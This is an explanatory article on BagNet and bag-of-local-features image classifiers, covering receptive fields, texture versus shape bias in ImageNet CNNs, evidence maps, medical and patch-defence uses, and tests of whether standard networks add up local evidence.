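# Bag-of-local-features models and texture bias in ImageNet image classifiers

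## How an image classifier works, and what counts as local, texture and shape

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of what it shows. The standard design of the 2010s was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters at every position of the image, layer after layer. A CNN might recognise a bicycle by combining the wheels and frame into the outline of the whole machine. Or it might detect small pieces of tyre, spoke and chain and add up the evidence, ignoring where the pieces are. Researchers call a classifier that does the latter a bag-of-local-features model. A network has a texture bias when it classifies an object by its surface, such as elephant skin, where a person would go by its shape. Both ideas became prominent in 2018 and 2019, and both bear on how much global, structured computation image classifiers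 perform.

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and much of it from one network, ResNet-50. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet-50 and related networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained the networks on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and tested them on its 50,000 validation images.

### From pixels to class scores

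ResNet-50 takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. Its first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each colour. The network lays a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each value under it by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge from dark to light. Repeating this across the image is called a convolution. The filter moves two pixels at a time, a distance called the stride, so the layer produces a coarser grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. The network then sets negative values to zero, because without a non-linear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution with larger filters.

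Next, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, moving two positions at a time. Sixteen blocks of three convolutions each follow. In every block, the middle convolution has 3-by-3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, and the other two have 1-by-1 filters, which mix only the numbers at a single position. Each block also adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train. By the last block, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 and the description of each position has grown to 2,048 numbers.

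What happens next matters a good deal for everything that follows. The network averages the 2,048 numbers over the 49 positions and feeds the average to a linear classifier, which has one list of weights per class. The result for a class is its logit, a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. Write $h_p$ for the numbers at position $p$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant of class $c$. Then the logit is

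$$\ell_c \;=\; w_c \cdot \Big(\tfrac{1}{49}\sum_{p} h_p\Big) + b_c \;=\; \tfrac{1}{49}\sum_{p}\big(w_c \cdot h_p + b_c\big).$$

The two sides are equal because averaging and the classifier are both linear, so their order makes no difference. On the right-hand side, every position yields its own score for the class, and the logit is the mean of those scores. Shuffling the 49 positions would therefore leave the logit unchanged. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, use this equality to trace a decision back to single patches. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 ends in a step that ignores arrangement, so the arrangement of an object's parts can influence the answer only if earlier layers have encoded it in the individual $h_p$.

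Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through the labelled photographs, to raise the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Nobody specifies what the filters should detect, so they can come to detect any property of the images that helps predict the correct class.

Researchers report accuracy as top-1, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the true one, or top-5, the share whose true class is among the five highest-scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the annual competition on this data, explains that programs are allowed five guesses because annotators gave each image only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a program that answers "apple" isn't really wrong. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues,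 2018) lists a standard ResNet-50 at 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5, compared with a top-5 score of 0.5% for random guessing.

### How much of the image one unit can cover

The region of the input that can influence a given unit is the unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters (kernels) of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

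$$r \;=\; 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big).$$

Each layer adds its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. The multiplication is there because, after a stride of two, neighbouring positions on the grid lie two pixels apart in the image, so the same small filter reaches twice as far. The opening layers of ResNet-50 make a convenient example:

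| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Added width | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 7 pixels |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 11 pixels |
| First 3-by-3 convolution in a block | 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 pixels |

A 1-by-1 convolution does not enlarge the receptive field, because its kernel size minus one is zero. A designer can therefore limit the receptive field by replacing 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters and leaving most of the network unchanged. Brendel and Bethge used this method to make BagNet, a classifier that uses only small patches of the image.

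Araujo and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the input. The older networks AlexNet and VGG-16 have receptive fields of 195 and 212 pixels. Each of the 49 final positions in ResNet-50 could therefore in principle respond to the entire photograph, and the architecture does not prevent it from encoding where a wheel is relative to a frame.

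In practice, pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than pixels at the rim because they have many more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit on how far a trained network integrates information.

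There is some evidence that larger receptive fields improve accuracy. When Araujo and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of well-known CNNs against receptive-field size, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the size, so the gains diminished as the fields grew. But the networks with larger fields were also deeper or newer in other ways. The researchers only conjecture that a large field is needed, and propose testing this by varying kernel sizes and strides within one architecture.

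### Bags of features before deep learning

Classifiers that ignore how the parts of an image are arranged are older than deep networks, and for some years they were the best available. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) traces the name "bag of features" to text retrieval, where a program can represent a document by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order.

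Images have no words, so the method creates "visual words" from small image regions. The program samples a few thousand regions per image, either at conspicuous points such as corners or on a regular grid, and summarises each one in a local descriptor. The most popular descriptor, SIFT, divides the region into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness changes along eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the descriptors from the training images, and each cluster becomes a visual word. To describe a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to its nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. A conventional classifier, trained on these counts, predicts the label. Vocabularies could be large. O'Hara and Draper mention 100,000 visual words for a system that extracts 5,000 features per image, so at least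 95% of the counts are zero.

The counts do not record where the regions lie or how they are oriented relative to one another. They do preserve the layout inside each region, because a SIFT descriptor keeps its sixteen cells in order. Spatial pyramids, an extension from 2006, restored some of the layout among regions by dividing the image into quarters, dividing those into quarters again, and keeping a separate histogram for each part.

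If the classifier on top of the counts is linear, each region contributes a fixed amount to each class, whatever else the picture contains. This makes decisions easy to explain but sometimes absurd. In an example from Brendel and Bethge, a picture of only five unconnected wheels gives such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the model does not require a frame or a saddle.

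On ImageNet, bags of features and their extensions reached up to about 75% top-5 accuracy. The *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the 2011 winner used an extension called Fisher vectors and had a top-5 error of 25.8%. A year later a deep CNN won with 16.4%, while the runner-up, which also used Fisher vectors, had 26.2%. A program that counts better visual words would also score higher, so the scores alone cannot establish that an improvement of nearly ten points in one year came from a different way of recognizing images, though that was a natural assumption.

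### Texture, local shape and global shape

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish cues from features. A cue is a property of the object or image, such as its colour, texture or shape, while a feature is something the network has learned to detect. Following Gatys and colleagues, they define texture as an image region whose statistics are stationary, meaning roughly the same everywhere in it. Fur and a group of many bottles side by side both count as textures under this definition, but a single bottle does not. They define object shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

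That notion of shape is too broad for the experiments that test how large a stretch of contour a network needs. Local shape means the contours of a part of an object, visible within a small window. Global shape means the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts.

In a side view of a bicycle, the repeating chain links and tyre tread count as texture, while the saddle and pedals are local shapes. The global shape is two wheels of equal size, one behind the other, joined by a frame, with handlebars over the front wheel. When the camera is close, a window of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image area, holds only some spokes and a piece of rim. When the camera is farther back, the same window holds a complete wheel, and eventually the complete bicycle. In a picture filled by a long rack of parked bicycles, the wheels, which are part of the shape of a single bicycle, meet the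 definition of texture because they recur across the whole image with much the same statistics everywhere.

So the boundaries depend on scale and repetition, and no definition will make them sharp. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, described texture as "shape at a fine scale", and the vision scientist John Tsotsos described it as line segments grouped in the same alignment. Calling a classifier local is also different from saying it relies on texture. A classifier restricted to small windows cannot use global shape, but it may still recognise saddles and pedals by their contours, so its success would not prove that it relies on texture.

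### The two hypotheses in dispute by 2018

The common explanation of CNNs in the 2010s was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels or car windows, and late layers combine parts into objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote versions of it from Kriegeskorte and from a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. Several findings supported it. Zeiler and Fergus's method for visualising what units respond to often highlighted object parts in high layers. Kubilius and colleagues compared people and CNNs on many shape tasks and concluded that the networks implicitly learn human-like representations of shape. Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that CNNs weigh shape above colour, as children do, but Hosseini and colleagues reported contrary evidence a year later, and comparing shape with colour does not test the role of texture.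 There was also indirect evidence, since CNNs predicted activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway better than any other model, and people recognise objects mainly by shape.

The rival account, the texture hypothesis, holds that object textures matter more than global shapes for CNN recognition. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues summarised a network's activations in a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions. The matrix does not include the positions themselves, yet a linear classifier using it lost hardly any accuracy. CNNs could also recognise images whose global structure an algorithm had scrambled, but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture. This evidence was not decisive. CNNs may fail on sketches because they look unlike anything in the training photographs. Units high in a network also have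 receptive fields wide enough to hold whole parts of objects, so the Gram matrix may preserve more shape than its association with texture suggests.

The two hypotheses also don't cover all the possibilities. A network could detect wheels, saddles and pedals by their contours and then count them without checking how they fit together, which is more than recognizing texture but less than assembling an object. Brendel told Quanta Magazine that deep learning had clearly made a leap over the older models, though a smaller one than some people may have hoped.

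The answer matters to anyone trying to explain a network as an algorithm. A network that assembles parts has intermediate steps that can be found in its weights, but the full explanation of one that sums local evidence may be little more than a very long list of weak regularities. The answer also determines how much can be explained by discovering a mechanism for detecting shape, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a CNN from 2014. Even a precise mechanism accounts for a network's classifications only to the extent that they depend on it.

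## BagNet, a classifier that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge introduced BagNet in 2019 to test how well a classifier can perform using only local evidence. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which each position in the final feature map responds only to one small square of the image. It comes in three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named for the width of the square in pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the smallest square covers less than 0.2% of the area.

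### How the receptive field shrinks

BagNet replaces most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which keeps the receptive field small. The user still feeds in the whole photograph. In *bag of local features models*, the guide to their released code, Brendel and Bethge tell users not to cut up the image, because limiting the receptive field has the same effect.

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which applies BagNet-33 to a muscle disease, describes the order of the layers. The network opens with a 1-by-1 and then a 3-by-3 convolution, where ResNet-50 has its 7-by-7 filters and pooling layer. The sixteen blocks form four stages, and only the first block of each stage has a 3-by-3 filter. Five layers therefore widen the receptive field, and by Araujo and colleagues' formula each adds two pixels multiplied by the strides before it:

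| Position of the 3-by-3 filter | Product of earlier strides | Added width | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening layers | 1 | 2 | 3 pixels |
| First stage | 1 | 2 | 5 pixels |
| Second stage | 2 | 4 | 9 pixels |
| Third stage | 4 | 8 | 17 pixels |
| Fourth stage | 8 | 16 | 33 pixels |

BagNet-17 lacks the last of these filters, and BagNet-9 lacks the last two. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of tiny objects in large images, includes a layer-by-layer table of adapted BagNets that fits this pattern. Its 9-pixel version has no 3-by-3 filters in the third stage. With a 3-by-3 filter in all sixteen blocks, the same design would see patches 177 pixels wide, the width the table lists for the unrestricted network.

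The strides multiply to eight, so adjacent patches lie eight pixels apart. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same spacing for a BagNet used on retinal photographs. A 33-pixel square moving in eight-pixel steps has 24 positions across a 224-pixel image, giving 24 × 24 = 576 patches. ResNet-50's final feature map has only 49 positions. Horizontally adjacent patches share 25 of their 33 pixel columns.

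### From patch scores to a decision

BagNet computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a linear classifier turns these into one score for each of the 1,000 classes. The scores for a single class, laid out in their 24 by 24 positions, form an evidence map for that class. The network averages each map to get the logit and applies softmax to the 1,000 logits. If $x_p$ stands for the pixels of patch $p$ and $h$ for the stack of layers that describes a patch, then

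$$e_{c,p} = w_c\cdot h(x_p)+b_c,\qquad \ell_c=\frac{1}{576}\sum_{p} e_{c,p},\qquad P(c)=\frac{\exp(\ell_c)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)}.$$

BagNet's formula differs from ResNet-50's only in that $h$ receives a patch of 33 by 33 pixels instead of the whole photograph. Within each patch, BagNet is still a deep non-linear network, so it can respond to the position of an eye relative to a beak if both fit in the patch.

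Brendel and Bethge trained the models with a standard script for ImageNet networks, using only whole-image labels. Nobody marked which patches contained the object, so the network had to learn from the averaged score which local patterns go with which label. Older bag-of-features models used SIFT descriptors and a clustering algorithm to fix the visual words before the classifier was trained. BagNet has no explicit visual words. Brendel and Bethge considered adding them but saw no benefit for explaining decisions.

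A toy image with three patches and two classes makes the arithmetic concrete:

| Patch | Score for "bicycle" | Score for "park bench" |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of a wheel | 6 | 0 |
| Saddle | 3 | 1 |
| Wooden slats | −3 | 2 |
| Mean (the logit) | 2 | 1 |

Softmax turns logits of 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 73% for the bicycle and 27% for the bench. Moving the saddle below the wheel, or the slats between them, only changes the order in which the program adds up each column, so the means and the probabilities stay the same. The order of the patch scores makes no difference. However, cutting a real photograph into squares and shuffling them can change the result, because the overlapping windows also cover the new seams and so include patches that did not exist before.

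The same arithmetic explains Brendel and Bethge's example of the five loose wheels. Suppose the patches on one wheel contribute 6 units in total to "bicycle", those on the frame 4, those on the saddle 3, and blank background nothing. A photograph of a complete bicycle then has 6 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 19 units, and a picture of five separate wheels has 30. Both totals are divided by 576, so the picture of the wheels gets the higher "bicycle" score. The example is a thought experiment and depends on the three extra wheels contributing more than the frame and saddle they replace. But whatever the patch scores are, the model cannot lower the total to account for the wheels being unconnected.

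Averaging also dilutes the evidence from a small object with evidence from its surroundings. Ten patches out of 576 get only 10/576 of the weight, however distinctive they are. *Needles in Haystacks* compared averaging with other ways of pooling, including keeping only the largest value. On images of scattered handwritten digits, where the task was to detect whether a 3 was present, keeping the largest value located the smallest targets best. The plain average makes decisions easy to trace, but other patch-based designs may do better on some tasks.

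### Accuracy, and what it costs

Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets in their work on texture bias, and their figures differ slightly from those of the original paper:

| Model | Top-5 accuracy, Brendel and Bethge | Top-5 accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | about 70% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 92.9% |

With 17-pixel windows, BagNet is about as accurate as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With 33-pixel windows, it is five or six percentage points behind ResNet-50. Saying that BagNet-33 "rivals" ResNet-50 hides the fact that it makes nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 leaves the true class out of its five guesses for 7.1% of the images, and BagNet-33 does so for 12.4% or 13.6%, depending on the source. BagNet-9 makes more than four times as many errors as ResNet-50.

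The best of the older bag-of-features models scored about 75%, roughly 18 points below ResNet-50. BagNet-33 closes 11 to 13 points of that gap without using the arrangement of the patches. Most of deep learning's apparent improvement on this benchmark could therefore have come from better local features.

Later training methods raised the scores. *PatchCURE* (2023), a study of defences against manipulated images, trained BagNets and ResNet-50 with a newer recipe and counted a prediction as correct only if the highest-scoring class was right. BagNet-17 reached 67.3%, BagNet-33 73.0%, a version with 45-pixel patches 74.7%, and ResNet-50 80.1%. The gain from larger patches shrank from 5.7 points between 17 and 33 pixels to 1.7 points between 33 and 45. BagNet-33 came within about three points of the older standard ResNet-50, which had 76.1%.

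Some of BagNet's extra errors may be due to its smaller size rather than to what lies outside the window, so the remaining gap is not a clean measure of the value of global shape. BagNet is smaller because a 1-by-1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3-by-3 filter. *Needles in Haystacks* compensated for this by multiplying the number of filters by 2.5 wherever it reduced the receptive field, but BagNet has no such correction.

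BagNet is slower than ResNet-50 despite having fewer weights. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNet at every patch size, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. They attribute the gap to the reduced downsampling. A final grid of 576 positions requires nearly twelve times as many calculations per layer at that stage as a grid of 49. The slowdown depends on the hardware and settings, and was only about 1.5 times in the tests of *PatchCURE*.

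In the appendix of the BagNet paper, Brendel and Bethge simplified the model further by setting every score in BagNet-33's evidence maps below a chosen threshold to zero and every score above it to one. In the toy image, a threshold of 2.5 would leave "bicycle" with two ones and "park bench" with none. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within three to four points of the original. Whether a patch supports a class at all evidently matters much more than how strongly it does. The simplified model counts the places in the image that look like the class, which is very close to the old idea of counting visual words.

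### The patches that decide

Because the logit is the mean of the evidence map, the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the decision. BagNet computes this map as part of classifying the image, whereas most other heatmaps for neural networks come from a separate method that estimates afterward which pixels mattered. The map does not show why a patch received its score, which is computed through dozens of layers.

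Brendel and Bethge looked at the maps for ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lay around the contours of objects or on conspicuous details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs were important. The background, such as the forest behind a deer, contributed little. Eyes and legs are local shapes, so these maps are not evidence that BagNet relies on texture alone.

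The researchers then searched all the validation images for the patches that scored highest for each class. They kept one set from images with that class label and another from images with a different label, which shows what can mislead the model. For book jackets, the first set showed lettering, and the second showed text from other sources, such as T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers. The model recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck and flamingos by their beaks, which made flamingos easy to confuse with storks.

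The strangest case is the tench, a large freshwater fish. The patches that gave the strongest evidence for this class often showed human fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch, so the tench pictures in ImageNet typically include a hand, and fingers predict the label. The same is true of the validation images, so a network that relies on fingers does well on the test, even though they would not help it recognize a tench swimming in a lake.

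Such patches are evidence about the benchmark as much as about the model. A patch is useful for classification if it is more common in one class than in the other 999, whether or not it belongs to the object. Having only one label per image adds to the confusion. In a photograph labelled "cleaver", BagNet-33 predicted "Granny Smith" because the green edges of some cucumber pieces looked like an apple. In another, labelled "miniskirt", it predicted "book jacket" because of prominent letters. VGG-16, an ordinary network with a large receptive field, also misclassified both images. The second mistake differs from the first in that the letters were really there, but the model took them for the subject of the picture.

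### Patch-based classifiers in security and medicine

Restricting a network to small patches also limits how many of its patch scores an attacker can change by placing a printed sticker in a scene. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels overlaps at most 64 of BagNet-33's 576 patches and cannot affect the other scores. The model is still not safe, because a plain average sets no limit on how much one patch can contribute. *PatchCURE* reports no guaranteed accuracy for unmodified BagNets against such a sticker. The paper's defence hides groups of patch features in turn and checks whether the answer changes. With this defence, BagNet-33 classified 70.8% of untouched images correctly, and for 42.2% of images the method could prove that no sticker of that size would change the correct answer. Defences that work on whole images can guarantee about 61%, but they need many passes through the network and are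 far slower.

Medical researchers have also taken up the idea, because doctors want to check what a program bases its diagnosis on. An early example, *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019), built three-dimensional BagNets to estimate a person's age and sex from a brain scan. Small receptive fields gave results comparable to those of a 177-pixel field, though the field's width affected the age estimates more than the sex estimates.

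The most thorough medical test is the 2025 study by Djoumessi and colleagues of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. They trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches on 34,350 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, so each patch covered about 0.4% of the image. To keep the evidence maps readable, they added a penalty to the training objective,

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |A^c_{ij}|,$$

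where CE is the usual classification loss and $A^c_{ij}$ is the evidence for class $c$ at position $(i,j)$. The penalty pushes the scores of irrelevant patches towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

BagNet classified 90.6% of the test images correctly, which is comparable to a ResNet-50 trained in the same way. Its small window did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, though it did so substantially on ImageNet. This is probably because early retinopathy appears as tiny bleeds and bulges in the blood vessels, which fit in a patch and mean much the same wherever they are. Both models' accuracy is also somewhat inflated because most of the photographs show healthy eyes. BagNet recognised 97.7% of the healthy eyes but only 70.9% of the diseased ones, many of which had a mild form that is difficult even for specialists.

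Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 of the photographs, and 96% of the regions that the model highlighted contained a lesion. In another experiment, six ophthalmologists graded photographs without help, then with the model's answer, and then with boxes around the patches that had contributed most. The explanations improved accuracy on mild cases by 17.5% and shortened screening by about a quarter. The experiment was small, with 60 images per task, and three of the six ophthalmologists were co-authors. But the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them, which meant the ophthalmologists could not simply trust it.

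*This actually looks like that* (2024) uses BagNet in a larger system that compares patches of a retinal scan with learned typical examples. BagNet limits each example to a small region of fixed size, whereas with an ordinary ResNet-50, by the paper's calculation, an example could depend on an area 427 pixels wide. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies BagNet's basic method to chest X-rays, scoring each patch separately and averaging the logits. It then multiplies the patch scores by the final class probabilities, which adds a little information about the whole image to the displayed map.

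Some recent designs deliberately drop BagNet's strict limit to small patches. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) joins a BagNet to a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of the image to one another. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* runs BagNet-33 alongside a second branch that uses context from the whole image. Doctors can still inspect local evidence in these systems, but the diagnosis is no longer a sum of evidence from independent patches.

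### What is sufficient and what networks do

BagNet supports two claims, the first much better than the second. The first, about the task, is that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. BagNet proves this by classifying them from small patches alone. Its accuracy is only a lower limit on what local evidence allows, because better patch-based models are possible, as the newer training recipe has demonstrated. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets this way, to measure how much of a task can be solved at each patch size.

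They also make the somewhat stronger claim that small features suffice "without any notion of spatial relationships". This is true of the relationships between patches, but BagNet can still use spatial relationships within each patch.

The result does not depend on convolutions either. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and exchanges information among all of them through an operation called attention. In *PatchCURE*, a transformer whose attention was limited to regions of 32 by 32 pixels reached 72.7% accuracy, almost the same as BagNet-33, while the unrestricted one reached 83.7%. Limiting attention to horizontal strips 16 pixels high and as wide as the image gave 77.4%. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) removed attention and found that pooling the evidence of independent patches "remains competitive". It then gradually restored attention and measured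 how much information passed between patches. About one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each additional bit still helped, but less than the one before.

The second claim is that ordinary networks, which can use the whole image, solve ImageNet in the same local way. BagNet's results cannot prove this, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and BagNet could use only local features. The claim is plausible because training rewards a network only for correct labels. If fingers and lettering are enough to produce those labels, there is little pressure to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Some pressure remains, though, since ResNet-50 makes about half as many errors as BagNet-33, and training rewards learning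 whatever prevents the other errors. Local evidence could also be sufficient without being the easiest thing to learn. An unrestricted network might learn the outline of a bicycle sooner than a long list of weak clues about spokes and tyres.

Brendel and Bethge lean towards the second claim, suggesting that deep networks improved on the older bags of features mostly through better fine-tuning, and much less through a different way of deciding. They base this on separate experiments in which they altered images and compared how BagNet and ordinary networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 responded.

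## Whether ordinary networks add up local evidence as BagNet does

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with four standard networks that can use the whole image. VGG-16 is a plain chain of 3-by-3 convolutions and pooling layers, followed by three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are much deeper and have shortcut connections that skip over blocks of layers. DenseNet-169 passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block.

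The comparisons test whether these networks share two properties of BagNet: the order of the patches makes no difference, and each patch contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. Some of the tests reveal more than others about how the networks work.

### Scrambling an image but keeping its local statistics

Brendel and Bethge used texture synthesis to scramble images because shuffling tiles would create new seams. The method, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, generates a new image with nearly the same local statistics as the original but a different layout.

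The program first feeds the original into a trained network, which was VGG-19 in the 2015 experiments. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of its responses across the image. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Suppose a filter for fur gives the responses (2, 0, 1) at three positions and a filter for dark spots gives (3, 0, 0). Their entry in the matrix is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 6. Reversing the order of the positions in both maps leaves the sum at 6, but moving only the spots to the second position, where there is no fur, reduces it to 0. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur.

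The program then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the new image's Gram matrices match the original's in several layers. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses this procedure, with a small change to how the layers are weighted.

The program produces more pebbles from a photograph of pebbles, but when given a photograph of an object, it keeps local regions intact and jumbles their layout. Matching higher layers as well makes the intact regions larger, because units in those layers have larger receptive fields.

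VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the texturised ones. Brendel and Bethge concluded that VGG relies on the statistics of local features rather than global shape, "in stark contrast to humans". They print examples in which the objects are hard to recognise, but give no accuracy figures for people. They also describe VGG-16 as little affected, although its error rate more than doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%. Still, a network that relied on the global outline would have lost far more accuracy.

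The result is informative because VGG-16's architecture lets it use layout. Its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position in the final feature map, whereas ResNet-50 averages over the positions. VGG-16 could have learned that wheels belong in the lower half of a bicycle picture, but it evidently doesn't rely much on such information.

The comparison with people is less fair, because the program adjusts the images until they produce the same statistics in a VGG network as the originals. Those statistics contain nearly all the information VGG needs to classify an image. The linear classifier that Gatys and colleagues trained on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network. VGG is therefore likely to give an image that preserves this matrix the same label as the original, however strange the image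 looks to a person. Images that preserved the statistics of human vision instead might be easier for people to classify and harder for VGG-16.

The scrambling is also incomplete, because the Gram matrices retain some information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the bottom left corner of some source images reappeared near that corner in the synthesised ones. They traced this to filters that respond only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads its input with zeros there.

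Texture synthesis does not work with ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggest that stronger interactions between distant image parts might be the reason, but a later finding points to the networks' shortcut connections instead. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, studied a related method that uses Gram matrices to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Removing the shortcuts from a ResNet-50 greatly improved the pictures, and adding shortcuts to a VGG-like network ruined them. Shortcuts had the same effect in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about objects.

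Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the way shortcuts add up responses. Each block adds its result to an input that is never negative, so a large response tends to grow from block to block. In the deep layers a few filters dominate, and the program matches their peaks and neglects everything else. Smoothing the responses with a softmax function largely solved the problem. The failure is therefore weak evidence that ResNets use global shape. The scrambling test leaves that question open for them, though smoothing might make it possible to run the test.

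### Whether losses from separate parts add up

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the effect of one image part depends on the others. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for image $x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change that masks one small square. If evidence is additive, then

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big].$$

The left side is the loss from masking all the squares at once, and the right side is the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. For BagNet-33, the two sides are exactly equal when the squares are more than 33 pixels apart, because no patch then overlaps two squares.

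A photograph of a bicycle shows how the equation can hold or fail. Suppose the "bicycle" logit is 10, and the experimenter masks the front wheel, the rear wheel, or both:

| Hypothetical network | Loss, front wheel only | Loss, rear wheel only | Sum | Loss, both wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds evidence from each wheel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Needs at least one wheel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Needs both wheels | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

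Only the first network is additive. In the second, either wheel can substitute for the other, so masking both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each alone. In the third, the evidence depends on both wheels being visible, so masking both has no more effect than masking one.

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row by filling it with its average colour. With squares 28 pixels wide, for example, the grid has 64 squares, and the mask covers 16 of them, each 28 pixels from its nearest masked neighbours. They compared one copy of the image with all 16 squares masked against 16 copies that each have one masked. Repeating this for different square sizes shows how additivity changes with scale.

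VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

These results use the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation, which measures whether they rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the separate losses for four photographs sum to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the joint losses are 6, 12, 18 and 24, the correlation is 1 even though each joint loss is three times what additivity predicts. A network in which parts consistently substitute for one another could therefore appear additive. Reporting the average ratio of the two sides as well would have revealed such a pattern.

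The design also varies the size of the squares with the distance between them. Larger squares remove larger pieces of the object, so a change in the correlation might come from what the mask covers rather than from how far apart the squares are.

Masking can also create patterns that the network treats as evidence. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) covered more and more 16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs with grey and measured ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all degrees of masking. Accuracy was 37% when the most important squares were covered first but only 24% when squares were covered at random, although random covering removes less of the relevant content. The paper attributes this to scattered squares resembling a maze or a crossword, whereas the important squares tend to form one connected area. With a masking technique that keeps the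 covered areas out of the computation in every layer, the order reversed, and accuracy was 48% when the most important squares were covered first and 58% when squares were covered at random.

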